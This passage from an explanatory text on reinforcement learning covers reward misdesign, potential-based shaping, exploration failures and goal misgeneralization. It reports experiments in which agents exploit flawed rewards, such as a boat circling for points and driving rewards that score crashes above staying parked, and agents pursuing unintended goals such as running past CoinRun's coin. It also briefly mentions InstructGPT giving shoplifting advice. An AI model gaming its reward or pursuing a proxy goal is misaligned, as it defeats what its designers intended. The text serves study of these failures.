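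Rewarding the agent only for being fed would have worked with any of the available algorithms. But 97% of the participants added something else, and 53% submitted a reward whose best policy was wrong for at least one placement of the food and water. One participant ranked being fed and not thirsty as best and being hungry and thirsty as worst, and considered avoiding thirst more important than avoiding hunger. Under the resulting reward, the agent received 0.3 for every step on which it was hungry but not thirsty, and −1 for every step on which it was both. The best policy was to stay at the water and drink forever, because the agent could become thirsty on the way to the food and would then lose 1 on every step back.

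Booth and colleagues found that about 83% of participants made the mistake of rating how good each state was on its own, while only 30% mentioned that rewards add up over time. A state with a small positive reward becomes very attractive if the agent can stay in it for 200 steps, collecting that reward each time.

A subtler problem with trial and error is that the reward may work only with the algorithm the designer happened to use. Booth and colleagues trained agents on 5,196 rewards for this task under different settings and ranked the rewards by how long the agents stayed fed. The rankings for γ = 0.99 and γ = 0.8 had a correlation of only 0.07. Of the 22 participants who tried several rewards and submitted one that was valid in at least the easy layouts, 15 had discarded a reward that did much better with some standard algorithm than the one they kept. This is one task in one tiny world,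 so the percentages may not carry over to robots or cars. But the task was also very easy, with only four numbers to choose, and most of these participants still got it wrong.

### Published rewards for driving

Experts with more time make similar mistakes. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, reviewed 19 publications that used reinforcement learning to train simulated self-driving cars, most of them from leading conferences and journals. They judged that 13 rewarded particular ways of driving as well as the results, such as staying near the centre of the lane, not changing lanes, or steering straight. A good driver would sometimes do the opposite. One of the 13, about a racing game, reported that its cars missed the best line through the track because the reward kept them in the middle.

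Knox and colleagues worked out the full reward for ten of the publications, often by writing to the researchers. They could test nine of these rewards by comparing a car that never leaves its parking space with one that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. Anyone would prefer the parked car, but seven of the nine rewards gave the crash a higher return. Knox shows how this can happen in *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*. If a car earns 1 for each stretch of road and loses 1 for a crash, driving four stretches and then crashing earns 3, while staying parked earns 0.

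A larger penalty for crashing corrects the order of the outcomes, but driving may still have a higher expected return than staying parked even when the car crashes far too often. Suppose a successful trip earns 10, a crash earns −50 and staying parked earns 0. A car that crashes on one trip in ten has an expected return of 4, so driving is still better than staying parked. Staying parked is better only if the car crashes on more than one trip in six. To lower that limit to one trip in 10,000, the penalty would have to be about 100,000.

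Knox and colleagues calculated this break-even point for the nine rewards and compared it with American accident rates. Under all nine, a car could crash more often than a drunk 16- or 17-year-old and still score better by driving than by staying parked. Even under the strictest reward, the break-even crash rate was about 4,700 times the researchers' rough estimate for that teenager.

These figures describe only the rewards, not how the cars drove. A crash still earned less than a completed trip, so an agent that learned to drive well would have had a reason to avoid crashing. The researchers may also have had good reason to keep the penalty low, because an untrained agent that crashes constantly will quickly learn not to move if each crash carries a penalty of 100,000. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its proper value as the driving improves. They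 also recommend writing down the true reward separately from any extra guidance. None of the eight fully documented publications that used such guidance had done this.

### Guidance that an agent cannot farm

There is one kind of extra reward that provably leaves the best policy unchanged. The designer picks a function Φ (phi), called the potential, which gives each state a number, such as a rough estimate of how promising it is. Whenever the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives its normal reward plus

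F(s,s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

This is the potential-based shaping of Ng and colleagues, now with discounting included. To see why it is safe, add up the extra rewards over an episode that visits the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, discounting each as usual:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The first bracket contains +γΦ(s₁) and the second contributes −γΦ(s₁), so they cancel. The same happens to γ²Φ(s₂) and every later term except the last. After T steps, the sum has collapsed to

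γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

If the designer gives every final state a potential of zero, the first term is zero. If the episode never ends, the term shrinks to zero as long as γ is below 1 and the potential is bounded. That leaves −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the agent started. The extra reward therefore changes every policy's return by the same amount, so the policy that was best without it is still best.

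In the maze, the original bonus of 0.1 on the marked square made hopping on and off repeatedly worth about 5. Suppose instead that the square has a potential of 0.1 and its neighbours have 0. With γ = 0.99, stepping on gives a reward of 0.099. Stepping off gives −0.1, which is discounted to −0.099 because it comes one step later. Each round trip therefore adds zero in total, however often the agent repeats it.

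(When potentials are negative, a loop can show a small profit. With Φ = −10, going round a two-step loop forever collects 10 in total. Walking straight to the exit also collects 10, so the loop still has no advantage.)

Designers can easily mishandle final states. If a time limit ends the episode while the agent is on the marked square, and the designer has left that square's potential at 0.1, the leftover term rewards the agent for ending there.

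Ng and colleagues also proved that for any additional reward that isn't potential-based, there is some environment in which it changes the best policy. A designer who knows the environment well may still succeed with such a reward, and many do. According to *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, most successes of reinforcement learning in robotics have used direct shaping, which doesn't guarantee that the best policy stays the same.

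A safe bonus does not always help. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, showed that for Q-learning and similar methods, adding the bonus has the same effect as using Φ as the agent's initial estimate of each state's value. A good estimate speeds up learning, but a bad one can make it much slower. The ideal potential would be each state's true value under the best policy, which the agent has yet to learn.

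The theorem also takes the original reward as given. In the earlier calculation with a prize of 10 for finishing the race, circling was worth about 9.5 and finishing about 3.7. Suppose a designer adds a potential that rises as the boat approaches the finish, from −5 at the start to 0 at the line. The bonus adds 5 to both, so circling is now worth about 14.5 and finishing about 8.7. The boat may find the finish earlier in training, but circling is still the best policy.

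## How agents get stuck

The boat that circled its lagoon found a policy with a very high return. Other agents get stuck on a policy with a low return because they never receive a reward to learn from, early rewards lead them away from the best solution, or they commit to a mediocre option too soon.

### When no reward arrives

Suppose a corridor has 20 junctions. At each one the agent turns left or right, and a wrong turn ends the episode. The only reward is 1 for reaching the end. An agent that turns at random reaches the end with probability (1/2)²⁰, or once in 1,048,576 episodes on average. Half of its episodes end at the first junction, and it gets past the tenth in only about one in a thousand episodes.

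The failed episodes contain enough information to solve the corridor, because each one reveals a wrong turn. An agent that remembered these turns and never repeated one would fail at most 20 times, and about 10 times on average, before it got through. A policy-gradient agent can't use this information, because its return is 0 whether it fails at the first junction or the last.

*Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (Osband, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) describes a similar task called deep-sea exploration. A boat starts in the top left corner of a grid with N rows and N columns. At each step it moves down one row and either left or right. A chest in the bottom right corner holds either treasure, which gives a reward of 1, or a bomb, which gives a reward of −1. The boat reaches the chest only if it goes right every time. With N = 50, a boat that steers at random opens the chest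 about once in 10¹⁵ episodes.

Each move to the right also carries a penalty of 0.01/N. This is tiny compared with the reward for the treasure, but an agent that has never reached the treasure learns only that moving right is penalized and moving left is not. Learning from reward then makes it less likely to find the treasure than if it had kept choosing moves at random.

In *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience*, Luo (2026) ran agents on DeepSea, a benchmark of this kind, for 12,000 episodes each. Each agent used one of three methods: A2C, a policy-gradient method with a critic; DQN (deep Q-network), which is Q-learning with a neural network; or Disco103, a learning rule that an automated search discovered. The table shows how many runs reached the goal at least once.

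| Grid size | Random policy | A2C | DQN | Disco103 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 100 of 100 | 15 of 15 | 13 of 15 | 11 of 15 |
| 14 | 75 of 100 | 12 of 15 | 5 of 15 | 6 of 15 |
| 16 | 32 of 100 | 5 of 15 | 3 of 15 | 0 of 15 |

Reaching the corner of a 14 × 14 grid takes 13 correct moves in a row. Random moves have a 1 in 8,192 chance of doing this in one episode and about a 77% chance over 12,000 episodes, which is close to the random results. DQN and Disco103 reached the corner in only about a third of their runs. The penalty for moving towards the goal is a likely reason, although these results don't isolate its effect.

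Better exploration does not always help a weak learning algorithm. *Curious Explorer* (2021) used a task called Consecutive Crossroad Traps, which is similar to the 20-junction corridor. At a depth of 20, the basic policy-gradient method REINFORCE earned no reward, with or without the paper's exploration method. TRPO, a forerunner of PPO, learned much better with that method.

Random actions can also fail where there are no traps. In Mountain Car, a standard test problem, a car sits in a valley, and its engine is too weak to push it straight up the hill to the goal. It has to back up the opposite slope first and use the momentum. Random pushes mostly cancel out, so the car stays near the bottom. The agent receives the same negative reward at every step until it reaches the goal, so all episodes that run out of time have the same return.

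The negative reward helps some agents a little. If a Q-learning agent starts by valuing every action at zero, its estimate for each action it tries falls below zero, so the untried actions look better. This effect disappears when the reward is 0 everywhere except for 1 at the goal.

The best-known video game example of this failure is Montezuma's Revenge. In the first room, the player has to climb down ladders, swing across on a rope and jump over a rolling skull to reach a key, which gives the first points. The player loses a life by falling too far or touching the skull. The early deep Q-networks played many other Atari games as well as people but scored nothing in this one. Later agents with better exploration got much further. Many slightly different routes lead to the key, so one can't calculate the odds as for the corridor, but the agent still has to get a long series of moves right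 before it learns that any of them was useful. *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* (2026) compares the hardest tasks of this kind to "finding a needle in a haystack" and describes systematic exploration under sparse rewards as still poorly understood.

### When the reward leads the wrong way

A designer who rewards progress towards the goal can make the goal harder to reach. In Mountain Car, a reward for being close to the goal would discourage the car from backing up the opposite slope, which it must do to succeed. A reward like this is deceptive because following its early increases leads the agent away from the best solution.

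Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, tested how much harm this can do with a simulated robot in two mazes. Six of the robot's sensors measured the distance to the nearest wall, and four showed the rough direction of the exit. A small neural network, evolved rather than trained by reinforcement learning, turned these readings into movements. A robot solved the maze if it finished within five units of the exit, and each run had up to 250,000 trials to produce a successful robot.

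Lehman and Stanley compared three ways of scoring the robots and kept all other settings the same. The first gave higher scores to robots that finished closer to the exit. The second, novelty search, ignored the exit and scored each robot by how far it finished from the nearest finishing points of other robots, in the current population and in an archive of earlier discoveries. The third, a control, assigned scores at random.

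| Maze | Closeness to exit | Random scores | Novelty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easier maze | 40 of 40 runs | 21 of 40 | 40 of 40 |
| Harder maze | 3 of 40 | 4 of 40 | 39 of 40 |
| Harder maze with two outer walls removed | 2 of 100 | not tested | 5 of 100 |

Both mazes have dead ends that run close to the exit. In the easier one, selection for closeness still worked, although it took about 56,000 trials on average and novelty search took about 18,000. In the harder one, a robot has to pass through areas much further from the exit before it can get there. Robots selected for closeness gathered in the dead ends, and they solved the maze no more often than robots with random scores. (A later passage of the paper gives 4 successes instead of 3 for closeness, which makes no difference to the conclusion.)

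Novelty search got out because dead ends stop being new. Once several robots have finished in one, finishing there again scores little, and selection favours robots that end up elsewhere. In a closed maze, robots that keep finishing in new places will eventually finish at the exit. With two outer walls removed, they could keep finding new places in the empty space outside, and the method's advantage almost vanished. The method also depends on a suitable measure of novelty. When the researchers measured novelty only by distance from the exit, so that places equally far from it counted as the same, the method solved the closed maze in just 11 of 40 runs.

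Potential-based shaping does not fully protect a reinforcement learning agent from a deceptive maze. If the potential is closeness to the exit, Wiewiora's result implies that a Q-learning agent starts with high value estimates for squares near the exit. If some of those squares are in a dead end, the agent goes there first and has to unlearn the estimates before it looks elsewhere.

A reward can also mislead an agent by discouraging exploration. In *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory*, Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen (2026) trained PPO agents to cross a grid along an invisible path. Stepping off the path sent the agent back to the start, so it had to find the path by trial and error and remember it. When the only reward was 1 for reaching the end, agents with some form of memory succeeded in 14% to 20% of test episodes.

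The researchers then added a penalty of 1/128 for every step off the path. The reward for success still equalled 128 of these penalties, but every agent's success rate fell to zero. The agents learned to stay on familiar safe squares until the 128-step limit ran out. Their actions there remained very random, so a designer who monitored only the policy's entropy would have thought they were still exploring.

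### Settling too early

Suppose an agent faces ten two-way choices. At the first, one side leads to a nearby exit worth 0.1, and the other leads into a corridor with nine more junctions. A wrong turn at any of those junctions ends the episode with no reward, and the exit at the far end is worth 1. An agent that turns at random reaches the far exit on average once in 1,024 episodes.

If we ignore discounting, the near exit earns 0.1, while the corridor earns 1/512 on average, or about 0.002, because the agent still turns at random inside it. Training therefore favours the near exit, which is the better choice for an agent that turns at random. The corridor becomes better only when the agent gets through it more than one time in ten, which requires turning the right way about 77% of the time at every junction. But the agent improves at those junctions only when it reaches the far exit. At the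 start of training, the average push towards the near exit is about 50 times as strong as the push towards the correct turn at any junction in the corridor.

Once the policy chooses the near exit 99% of the time, the agent reaches the far exit only once in 51,200 episodes. If a designer collected another million episodes with this policy, about 990,000 would end at the near exit and about 20 at the far one, whereas the untrained policy would have reached the far exit nearly 1,000 times. The extra data would give a more accurate estimate of what the corridor is worth to an agent that turns at random inside it, but that value is still 0.002. If the policy starts choosing the near exit 99.9% of the time, the agent reaches the far exit once in 512,000 episodes. The agent could learn more from its few successes by storing them and training on them repeatedly, but methods like PPO discard each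 batch of experience after a few passes.

A similar effect appeared in another version of the grid with the invisible path, where Malegaonkar and colleagues gave the agents a tiny reward for returning to squares they had already visited. Collecting it forever would be worth at most about 0.16, compared with 1 for success. Even so, the agents with memory succeeded in only 2% to 7% of test episodes.

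An agent can get stuck on the worse of two options. *Beyond variance reduction* (Chung, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) studied a choice between an option with a reward of 1 and one with a reward of 0. Policy-gradient methods compare each reward with a baseline, usually an estimate of the expected return. The researchers set the baseline to −1, which is far too low. A reward of 0 then counts as better than expected, so each time the agent picks that option, the algorithm makes it more likely. In 100 runs at each of three step sizes, the share that ended up stuck on the zero-reward option rose with step size, from 5% to 14% to 22%.

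Chung and colleagues proved that even a sensible baseline can fail. An agent choosing between three options worth 1, 0.7 and 0 can get stuck on 0.7 even with the baseline that minimises the noise in its updates. They used a policy-gradient variant that makes large changes when it samples a rare action. The ordinary version is safer in theory, but it can still stay near a bad policy for a very long time. In a grid of four rooms, with goals worth 0.3 and 0.6 next to the starting room and a goal worth 1 in the furthest room, agents with low baselines again settled early on poor behaviour. Agents with high baselines kept their behaviour more varied and earned more, but never fully settled on the best route.

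Agents can get stuck even without noise. In *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) constructed a case in which the agent starts with at least a one-in-six chance of choosing the best option. They proved that the basic policy-gradient update can drive this chance almost to zero while the average reward keeps rising, and that the agent then needs exponentially many steps to recover. The proof assumes exact gradients, which is like having unlimited data at every step.

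An agent can earn more reward on average while the best option becomes less likely. Suppose the best answer to a question is worth 1 and has a probability of 10%. Another answer is worth 0.9 and has a probability of 60%, and thousands of worthless answers share the remaining 30%. The average reward is 0.64. The update changes each answer's score by its probability times its advantage, which is its reward minus the average. The best answer's score rises by 0.1 × 0.36 = 0.036, and the second-best's by 0.6 × 0.26 = 0.156. Each worthless answer is so rare that its score hardly changes. The new scores give the second-best answer a probability of about 63% and the best answer 9.4%, while the average reward rises to about 0.67.

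Chung and colleagues propose collecting data with a different policy, one that tries every action often enough, and correcting the updates for the difference. They proved that, for one-step choices like theirs, the agent then converges to the best option with any bounded baseline. In the ten-choice example, if the agent collected data by turning at random, it would again reach the far exit once in 1,024 episodes on average. That would undo the early commitment but would not shorten the corridor.

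Avoiding getting stuck can also slow learning. *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization* (2021) proved that an algorithm can be sure of reaching the best policy only if it reacts slowly when it keeps sampling a worse action. In larger tasks, an agent whose behavior determines its training data may learn one thing at a time, because once it has mastered one part of a task, it collects little data about the others. Schaul, Borsa and colleagues (2019), in *Ray Interference*, traced some of the long plateaus in training to this effect. An agent on such a plateau may still improve later, so a flat return does not prove that it is permanently stuck.

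### What theory guarantees in small environments

Some algorithms provably explore an environment efficiently when it is small enough for the agent to keep a separate record of every state. Many of them are optimistic, meaning they assume that anything untested is as good as it could plausibly be. In the deep-sea task, an optimistic agent assumes that the chest holds treasure, so it goes right whenever it knows how and finds out within N episodes whether the treasure is there.

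An agent that values only immediate information stops too soon, because once it has learned which action means "right" in the first square, going right again teaches it nothing immediately and slightly reduces its reward. Osband and colleagues use the term "deep exploration" for methods that also count what the agent could learn several steps later. In their own method, the agent randomly draws an estimate of each action's value from those that fit the data so far, and follows it for a whole episode. About half of these estimates include treasure, so the agent goes looking for it in about half of its episodes.

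| Method | Episodes to learn the best policy in an N × N grid |
|---|---|
| Take the action that looks best | may never learn it |
| Explore for immediate information only | may never learn it |
| Add random actions | grows in proportion to 2ᴺ |
| Assume the best until the data rule it out | grows in proportion to N |
| Follow a random plausible estimate | grows in proportion to N |

The guarantees usually concern regret, the total reward that the agent loses during learning compared with the best policy. An agent stuck at the near exit loses 0.9 in every episode, so its regret grows in proportion to the number of episodes. Osband and colleagues proved that, on average over a range of small environments and ignoring logarithmic factors, the regret of their method is at most about

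H√(SAHL)

where S is the number of states, A the number of actions, H the length of an episode and L the number of episodes. Because L is under the square root, the loss per episode halves each time the number of episodes quadruples. An agent with this guarantee cannot stay stuck forever.

S is also under the square root, so ten times as many states require ten times as many episodes for the same guarantee. An image of 100 black or white pixels has 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) possible states. In the worst case, the regret of any algorithm must grow at least as fast as H√(SAL), so a cleverer algorithm of the same kind would not solve this. The agent has to try every state if each one may be completely different from the others.

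Real environments allow a kind of generalisation that the guarantees above do not cover. Two screens of a game that differ in a few pixels, for example, usually call for the same action, and a neural network can learn from one what to do in the other. An agent that counts its visits to each exact screen may treat almost every screen as new. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control* (2026) says that methods for small environments cannot be applied directly in large or continuous ones, and that deep reinforcement learning relies on heuristics instead.

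### Finding a reward without learning from it

Recent work suggests that poor exploration is only part of the problem. In the DeepSea tests, A2C reached the goal of the 14 × 14 grid in 12 of 15 runs, but its success rate at the end of training was zero in the aggregated results. One lucky episode among thousands changed the policy too little for the agent to repeat it.

In *Is Exploration or Optimization the Problem for Deep Reinforcement Learning?*, Berseth (2025) measured the gap between the best experience an agent had collected and the average performance of its learned policy. Across several environments and algorithms, the best experience was two to three times better. Adding exploration bonuses or using larger networks widened the gap, so better exploration may produce good experience that the agent fails to use.

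The comparison probably exaggerates the problem, since the best of many episodes is partly luck. Someone who rolls a die many times has a best roll of 6 and an average of about 3.5, and no training would close that gap. The comparison is also of little use for agents that never find any reward, because their best episode is as bad as their average. Language models can be in this position on very hard problems. *POPE* (2026) found that rewarding a model for more varied choices of words hardly changed how many problems it failed in all eight attempts. *Why Do LLM Agents Fail in Exploring New Environments?* (2025) reports that exploration collapses when language model agents train on unfamiliar puzzles like Sokoban.

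Poor memory can also keep an agent stuck. When Malegaonkar and colleagues gave their agents a bonus for visiting new squares, the agent with the best memory network improved from 17% to 63% success on the original task with the invisible path. An agent with a GRU, an older type of memory network, improved only from 14% to 18%, and one without memory fell from 6% to almost zero. The bonus made agents search for the path, but they still had to remember it after each fall.

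## When the reward is right and the agent learns another goal

The maze agent that walked skilfully to an empty corner had a correct reward and did well in training, so it had neither exploited its reward nor got stuck. Langosco, Koch and colleagues produced this failure on purpose in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* by training agents in games where the intended goal always coincided with something else, and then separating the two.

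### The coin at the end of the level

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun, a simple platform game, to test how agents cope with levels they have not seen. The agent starts at the far left and has to get past obstacles and enemies to reach a single coin at the far right. The coin gives the only reward, and touching it ends the level.

Langosco and colleagues trained agents on such levels with PPO and then moved the coin to random places that the agents could reach. The agents still avoided the enemies and obstacles but generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level.

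The agents often collected the coin anyway, because it lay in their path. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *CoinRun* and found that the trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 levels. A program that only moved or jumped to the right got it in 55.50%. The small difference may just mean that the trained agent was better at staying alive. In one level, the trained agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it.

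Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable to test whether the agent was heading for the wall or simply moving right. The agent went through the wall all 114 times it got there. The critic, the network that predicts the return, gave its highest predictions when the agent was next to the wall, and the coin had no discernible effect on them. The policy had learned to move right and the critic had learned to value the wall, so their goals differed and neither was the intended one.

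Putting the coin in a random place in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. A commenter on *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures* (jbkjr and Langosco, 2021), an early account of the work, read the graph as showing that failures fell to about a third. This is a large effect for a weak signal, because an agent that misses the moved coin 41% of the time, as Armstrong's did, loses at most about 0.8% of its training reward when the coin is moved in 2% of levels.

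### Corners, colours and keys

Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to find cheese in mazes where the cheese was always in the top right corner. When they moved the cheese, the agent still went to the corner. Placing the cheese at random within a larger region around the corner helped, but the agent kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

In another maze, the goal was a yellow diagonal line placed at random, so the agent could not rely on its location. The test mazes contained a yellow gem and a red line. The agent went for the gem 89% of the time in 102 trials, excluding cases where the red line blocked the way. This is a failure only if the designer wanted the agent to seek lines, and the agent had no way to tell from training whether shape or colour mattered.

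The keys-and-chests task is different because the two goals never coincided exactly. The agent collects keys and uses up one for each chest it opens, and only opening a chest earns reward. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so it made sense to pick up every key. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests. The agent still collected all the keys before it opened the last chest, although half of them were useless and the detour reduced its discounted return. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the key icons in the corner of the screen that showed how many keys it was carrying.

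Researchers designed all these tasks to produce the failure, so the results don't show how common it is. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes a case that nobody had designed for this purpose. An agent had to visit coloured spheres in an unknown order, and in training it could often follow a partner that knew the order. When the researchers substituted a partner that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent still followed. It did far worse than an agent that moved at random, even though its observations included the penalties it was receiving.

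### Why the reward cannot choose between goals

In the original CoinRun levels, an agent rewarded for touching the coin would receive the same amount at the same moment as one rewarded for reaching the end. Each episode would therefore have the same return under either reward, and each action the same advantage. The policy-gradient update uses only the actions and these advantages, so it would change the network's parameters in the same way under both rewards. More training on the same levels cannot correct an agent that has learned the wrong goal, because no episode rewards the intended goal without equally rewarding the wrong one.

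Something other than the reward must therefore determine which goal the agent learns. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn whichever goal is easier, for example because it depends on simpler features or gives more frequent feedback. Moving right is simpler than recognising a coin, and an agent finds keys more often than it opens chests.

An agent can learn the wrong goal even when training contains evidence against it. In one of Shah and colleagues' experiments, an agent earned 1 for each apple it collected and lost 1 whenever a monster caught it. It could also collect shields, which protected it but earned nothing. Monsters were nearly always present in the 25-step training episodes, so putting shields first worked well enough. In test episodes of 200 steps, the agent often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. Agents trained on 100-step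 episodes had encountered periods without monsters, and they behaved correctly.

Unlike a reward hacker, the CoinRun agent loses reward by running past the coin. But it can be hard to tell whether the reward was wrong or the agent learned another goal. InstructGPT, a language model trained on human preferences, gave detailed advice on how to steal from a grocery store. Shah and colleagues suspected that its training included few harmful requests, so an informative answer had nearly always been the right one. But the people who rated its answers had instructions to put helpfulness above harmlessness, so they might have rewarded this answer too, in which case the reward was wrong.

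### Which wrong goal an agent learns

The preference for the yellow gem depended on details of the image, though it looks like a general tendency to go by colour. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained over 1,000 agents in a simpler version of the maze. They also noticed that shrinking the image for the original agent had made lines invisible about half the time, and gems only about a fifth of the time.

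An agent receives an image as separate red, green and blue channels, and yellow appears in both red and green. An agent that has learned to find the yellow line in the green channel can detect a yellow gem there but not a red line, so it seems to be following colour. A green line is also visible in that channel, and many agents chose it over a yellow gem. Agents whose training differed only in the random seed, which sets the network's initial parameters and the training levels, could have opposite preferences. The channel was only part of the explanation, since in mazes with black backgrounds an agent's preference between red and green lines accounted for only 56% of the variation in its choices between the gem and the red line.

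In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) found that shape usually mattered more than colour in their mazes. They trained 108 agents to reach an object with a particular shape and colour. Most of the agents were trained in two stages, each with its own goal. Each agent was then given a choice between the two objects in every possible pair of 24 objects, 276 pairs in all.

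The choices were surprisingly consistent. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent and modelled the probability of choosing object A over object B as

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(score_B − score_A))

Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the agent's more frequent choice in about 90% of the remaining pairs. The agents had therefore learned something like a ranking of objects, although they had never had to choose between two goals during training. Features of the first goal kept some of their value after the second stage of training, even when the second goal did not share them.

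Brown and Young could also partly predict these preferences from the training history. Their model gives each feature a value, and training on a goal raises the values of its features and of others that the network often confuses with them. When they fitted the model only to agents trained in one stage, it still predicted the choices of agents trained in two. This is a useful step towards forecasting a wrong goal before it causes trouble, but the model has so far worked only for one kind of network in simple mazes. A version that ignored the order of the training stages did almost as well.

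### Inside a maze agent

When an agent goes to the corner instead of the cheese, its behaviour alone does not show whether it represents the cheese. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, examined one of Langosco's networks, which had trained with the cheese somewhere in the top right 5 × 5 squares. They tested it in about 5,000 mazes where the routes to the cheese and the corner split.

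The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of these mazes, so it had not simply learned to go to the corner. It was more likely to go to the cheese when the cheese was close. Straight-line distance mattered even after the researchers accounted for the number of steps, which suggests that seeing the cheese nearby drew the agent towards it. Three measures of distance predicted with 82.4% accuracy whether the agent would reach the cheese.

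About halfway through, the network has 128 grids of numbers, each a rough map of the maze. Eleven of these maps had high values where the cheese was. The researchers replaced the values in these 11 maps with values from another maze that had its cheese in a different place. This changed the agent's most likely move at the fork in 40% of 200 mazes, compared with 11% when the cheese was in the same place in both mazes.

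Raising a single number in one map, out of 32,768 numbers at that layer, often sent the agent towards the matching part of the maze. This control was incomplete, and moving the actual cheese worked better, so the network must also track the cheese in other ways. The researchers also recorded how adding cheese to a maze changed the numbers at this layer. Subtracting that change made the agent largely ignore the cheese, but adding the change again did not make the agent seek cheese more often.

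So the network contained both the intended goal and the wrong one, and the situation determined which one guided its behaviour. An agent like this could pass many tests with the cheese in new places and still fail when the cheese is far away.

### Training on the levels where the agent does worst

Adding a few levels with the coin elsewhere works if the designer knows that the coin's position matters. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues looked for a method that finds such levels without that knowledge in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025). Their method uses the agent's regret, measured here as the best possible return in a level minus the agent's own.

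Suppose the cheese is worth 1 and lies outside the corner in 1% of levels. An agent that always goes to the corner loses at most 0.01 on average, and ordinary training may not correct so small a loss. But its regret in those rare levels is close to 1. Minimax regret training has an adversary choose the levels where the agent's regret is highest, and trains the agent to minimize that regret. The agent then sees mostly levels with the cheese outside the corner until it learns to go to the cheese.

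If the agent can see the whole level, some policy acts optimally in every level, so the lowest possible worst-case regret is zero. An agent whose worst-case regret is within 0.05 of that minimum therefore falls at most 0.05 short of the best possible return in any level, and on average across any mixture of levels it meets later.

The method worked well in practice, though less well than in theory. Agents trained on randomly chosen levels learned the right goal only when the cheese was away from the corner in about 10% or more of the levels. All the regret-based methods succeeded when it was away from the corner in 1% of them. The strongest method made random edits to difficult levels and calculated the best possible return exactly. It succeeded in all three test tasks even when only one level in 100,000 distinguished the right goal from the wrong one. When no level did, it failed unless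 its edits could create one.

A designer usually can't calculate the best possible return, so the practical versions used the highest return the agent had achieved in each level. In a keys-and-chests task, agents rarely did well by chance when chests were scarce. Their best return was therefore low, their regret looked small, and the adversary passed over the levels the agents most needed. The level-editing method then did worse than choosing levels at random. The approach also assumes that the reward is still correct in these unusual levels, where designers are most likely to have overlooked something.

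Armstrong and colleagues took another approach with a proprietary algorithm. Their agent observed 50 levels where the coin had been moved, without receiving any reward there, and produced two candidate rewards that both fitted its original training. A person chose the right one from two pictures. After further training on that reward, the agent got the coin in 71.70% of levels. The method needed very little human input, but it required examples of the new situation.

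### What a curiosity bonus could change

A curiosity bonus rewards an agent for reaching unfamiliar states, which varies the agent's experience within a level. That could help when the agent's own routine creates the misleading pattern. In *Bad Habits*, Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023) trained agents in a T-shaped maze where a green or purple signal at the start showed which of two goals was correct. The agents learned to take a different path for each signal. They could then forget the signal and use their position to decide where to go. When the researchers added ice that pushed agents from one path to the other, the agents could no longer choose the correct goal.

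An agent that sometimes switched paths during training would have learned not to rely on its position. *Breaking Habits* (2025) distinguishes this problem of generalising to other routes through the same environment from that of generalising to a changed environment. A novelty bonus could plausibly help an agent generalise to other routes.

A curiosity bonus can't help in the original CoinRun levels, because the coin is at the end of the level however thoroughly the agent explores. A reward for the coin and a reward for reaching the end stay equal at every step when the same bonus is added to both, so training still can't favour one goal over the other. Similarly, a curious agent could approach the yellow line from every direction and never find out whether its colour or its shape mattered.

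Curiosity might help indirectly if the training set already includes some levels where the two goals lead to different behavior. In the keys-and-chests task, an agent that explored more might achieve a high return in a level with few chests. The adversary would then calculate how far the agent's usual return in that level fell below the high one, and choose the level more often.

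## Ways of rewarding an agent for exploring

A curiosity bonus is one kind of intrinsic reward, which the agent calculates for itself. Nearly all methods of this kind train the agent on the sum

r = r_task + β · r_int

where r_task is the ordinary reward, r_int is the intrinsic reward, and β is a weight that the designer chooses. The learning algorithm stays the same, since PPO or Q-learning can maximise this sum like any other reward. The methods differ in how they calculate r_int, and therefore in what the agent looks for.

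The bonus's weight, β, is hard to set. If an agent earns a reward of 1 for leaving a maze and 1 for each new square it visits, it has as much reason to enter a new square in a side passage as to leave. If each new square earns only 0.0001, the bonus may be too weak to affect training. Most bonuses are also not potential-based, so they can change which policy is best while they last. In *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis (2025) therefore want a bonus that is large early in training and fades to zero as the agent learns its environment. Designers can also reduce β over time.

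Jürgen Schmidhuber published two of the earliest proposals in 1991. In one, the agent has a model that predicts what will happen next, and the agent earns a reward when the model is wrong. In the other, the agent earns a reward when the model improves. Later researchers developed both ideas, and others started from the simpler idea of counting how often the agent has been somewhere.

### Visit counts

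If N(s) is the number of times the agent has visited state s, the usual bonus is

r_int = 1/√N(s)

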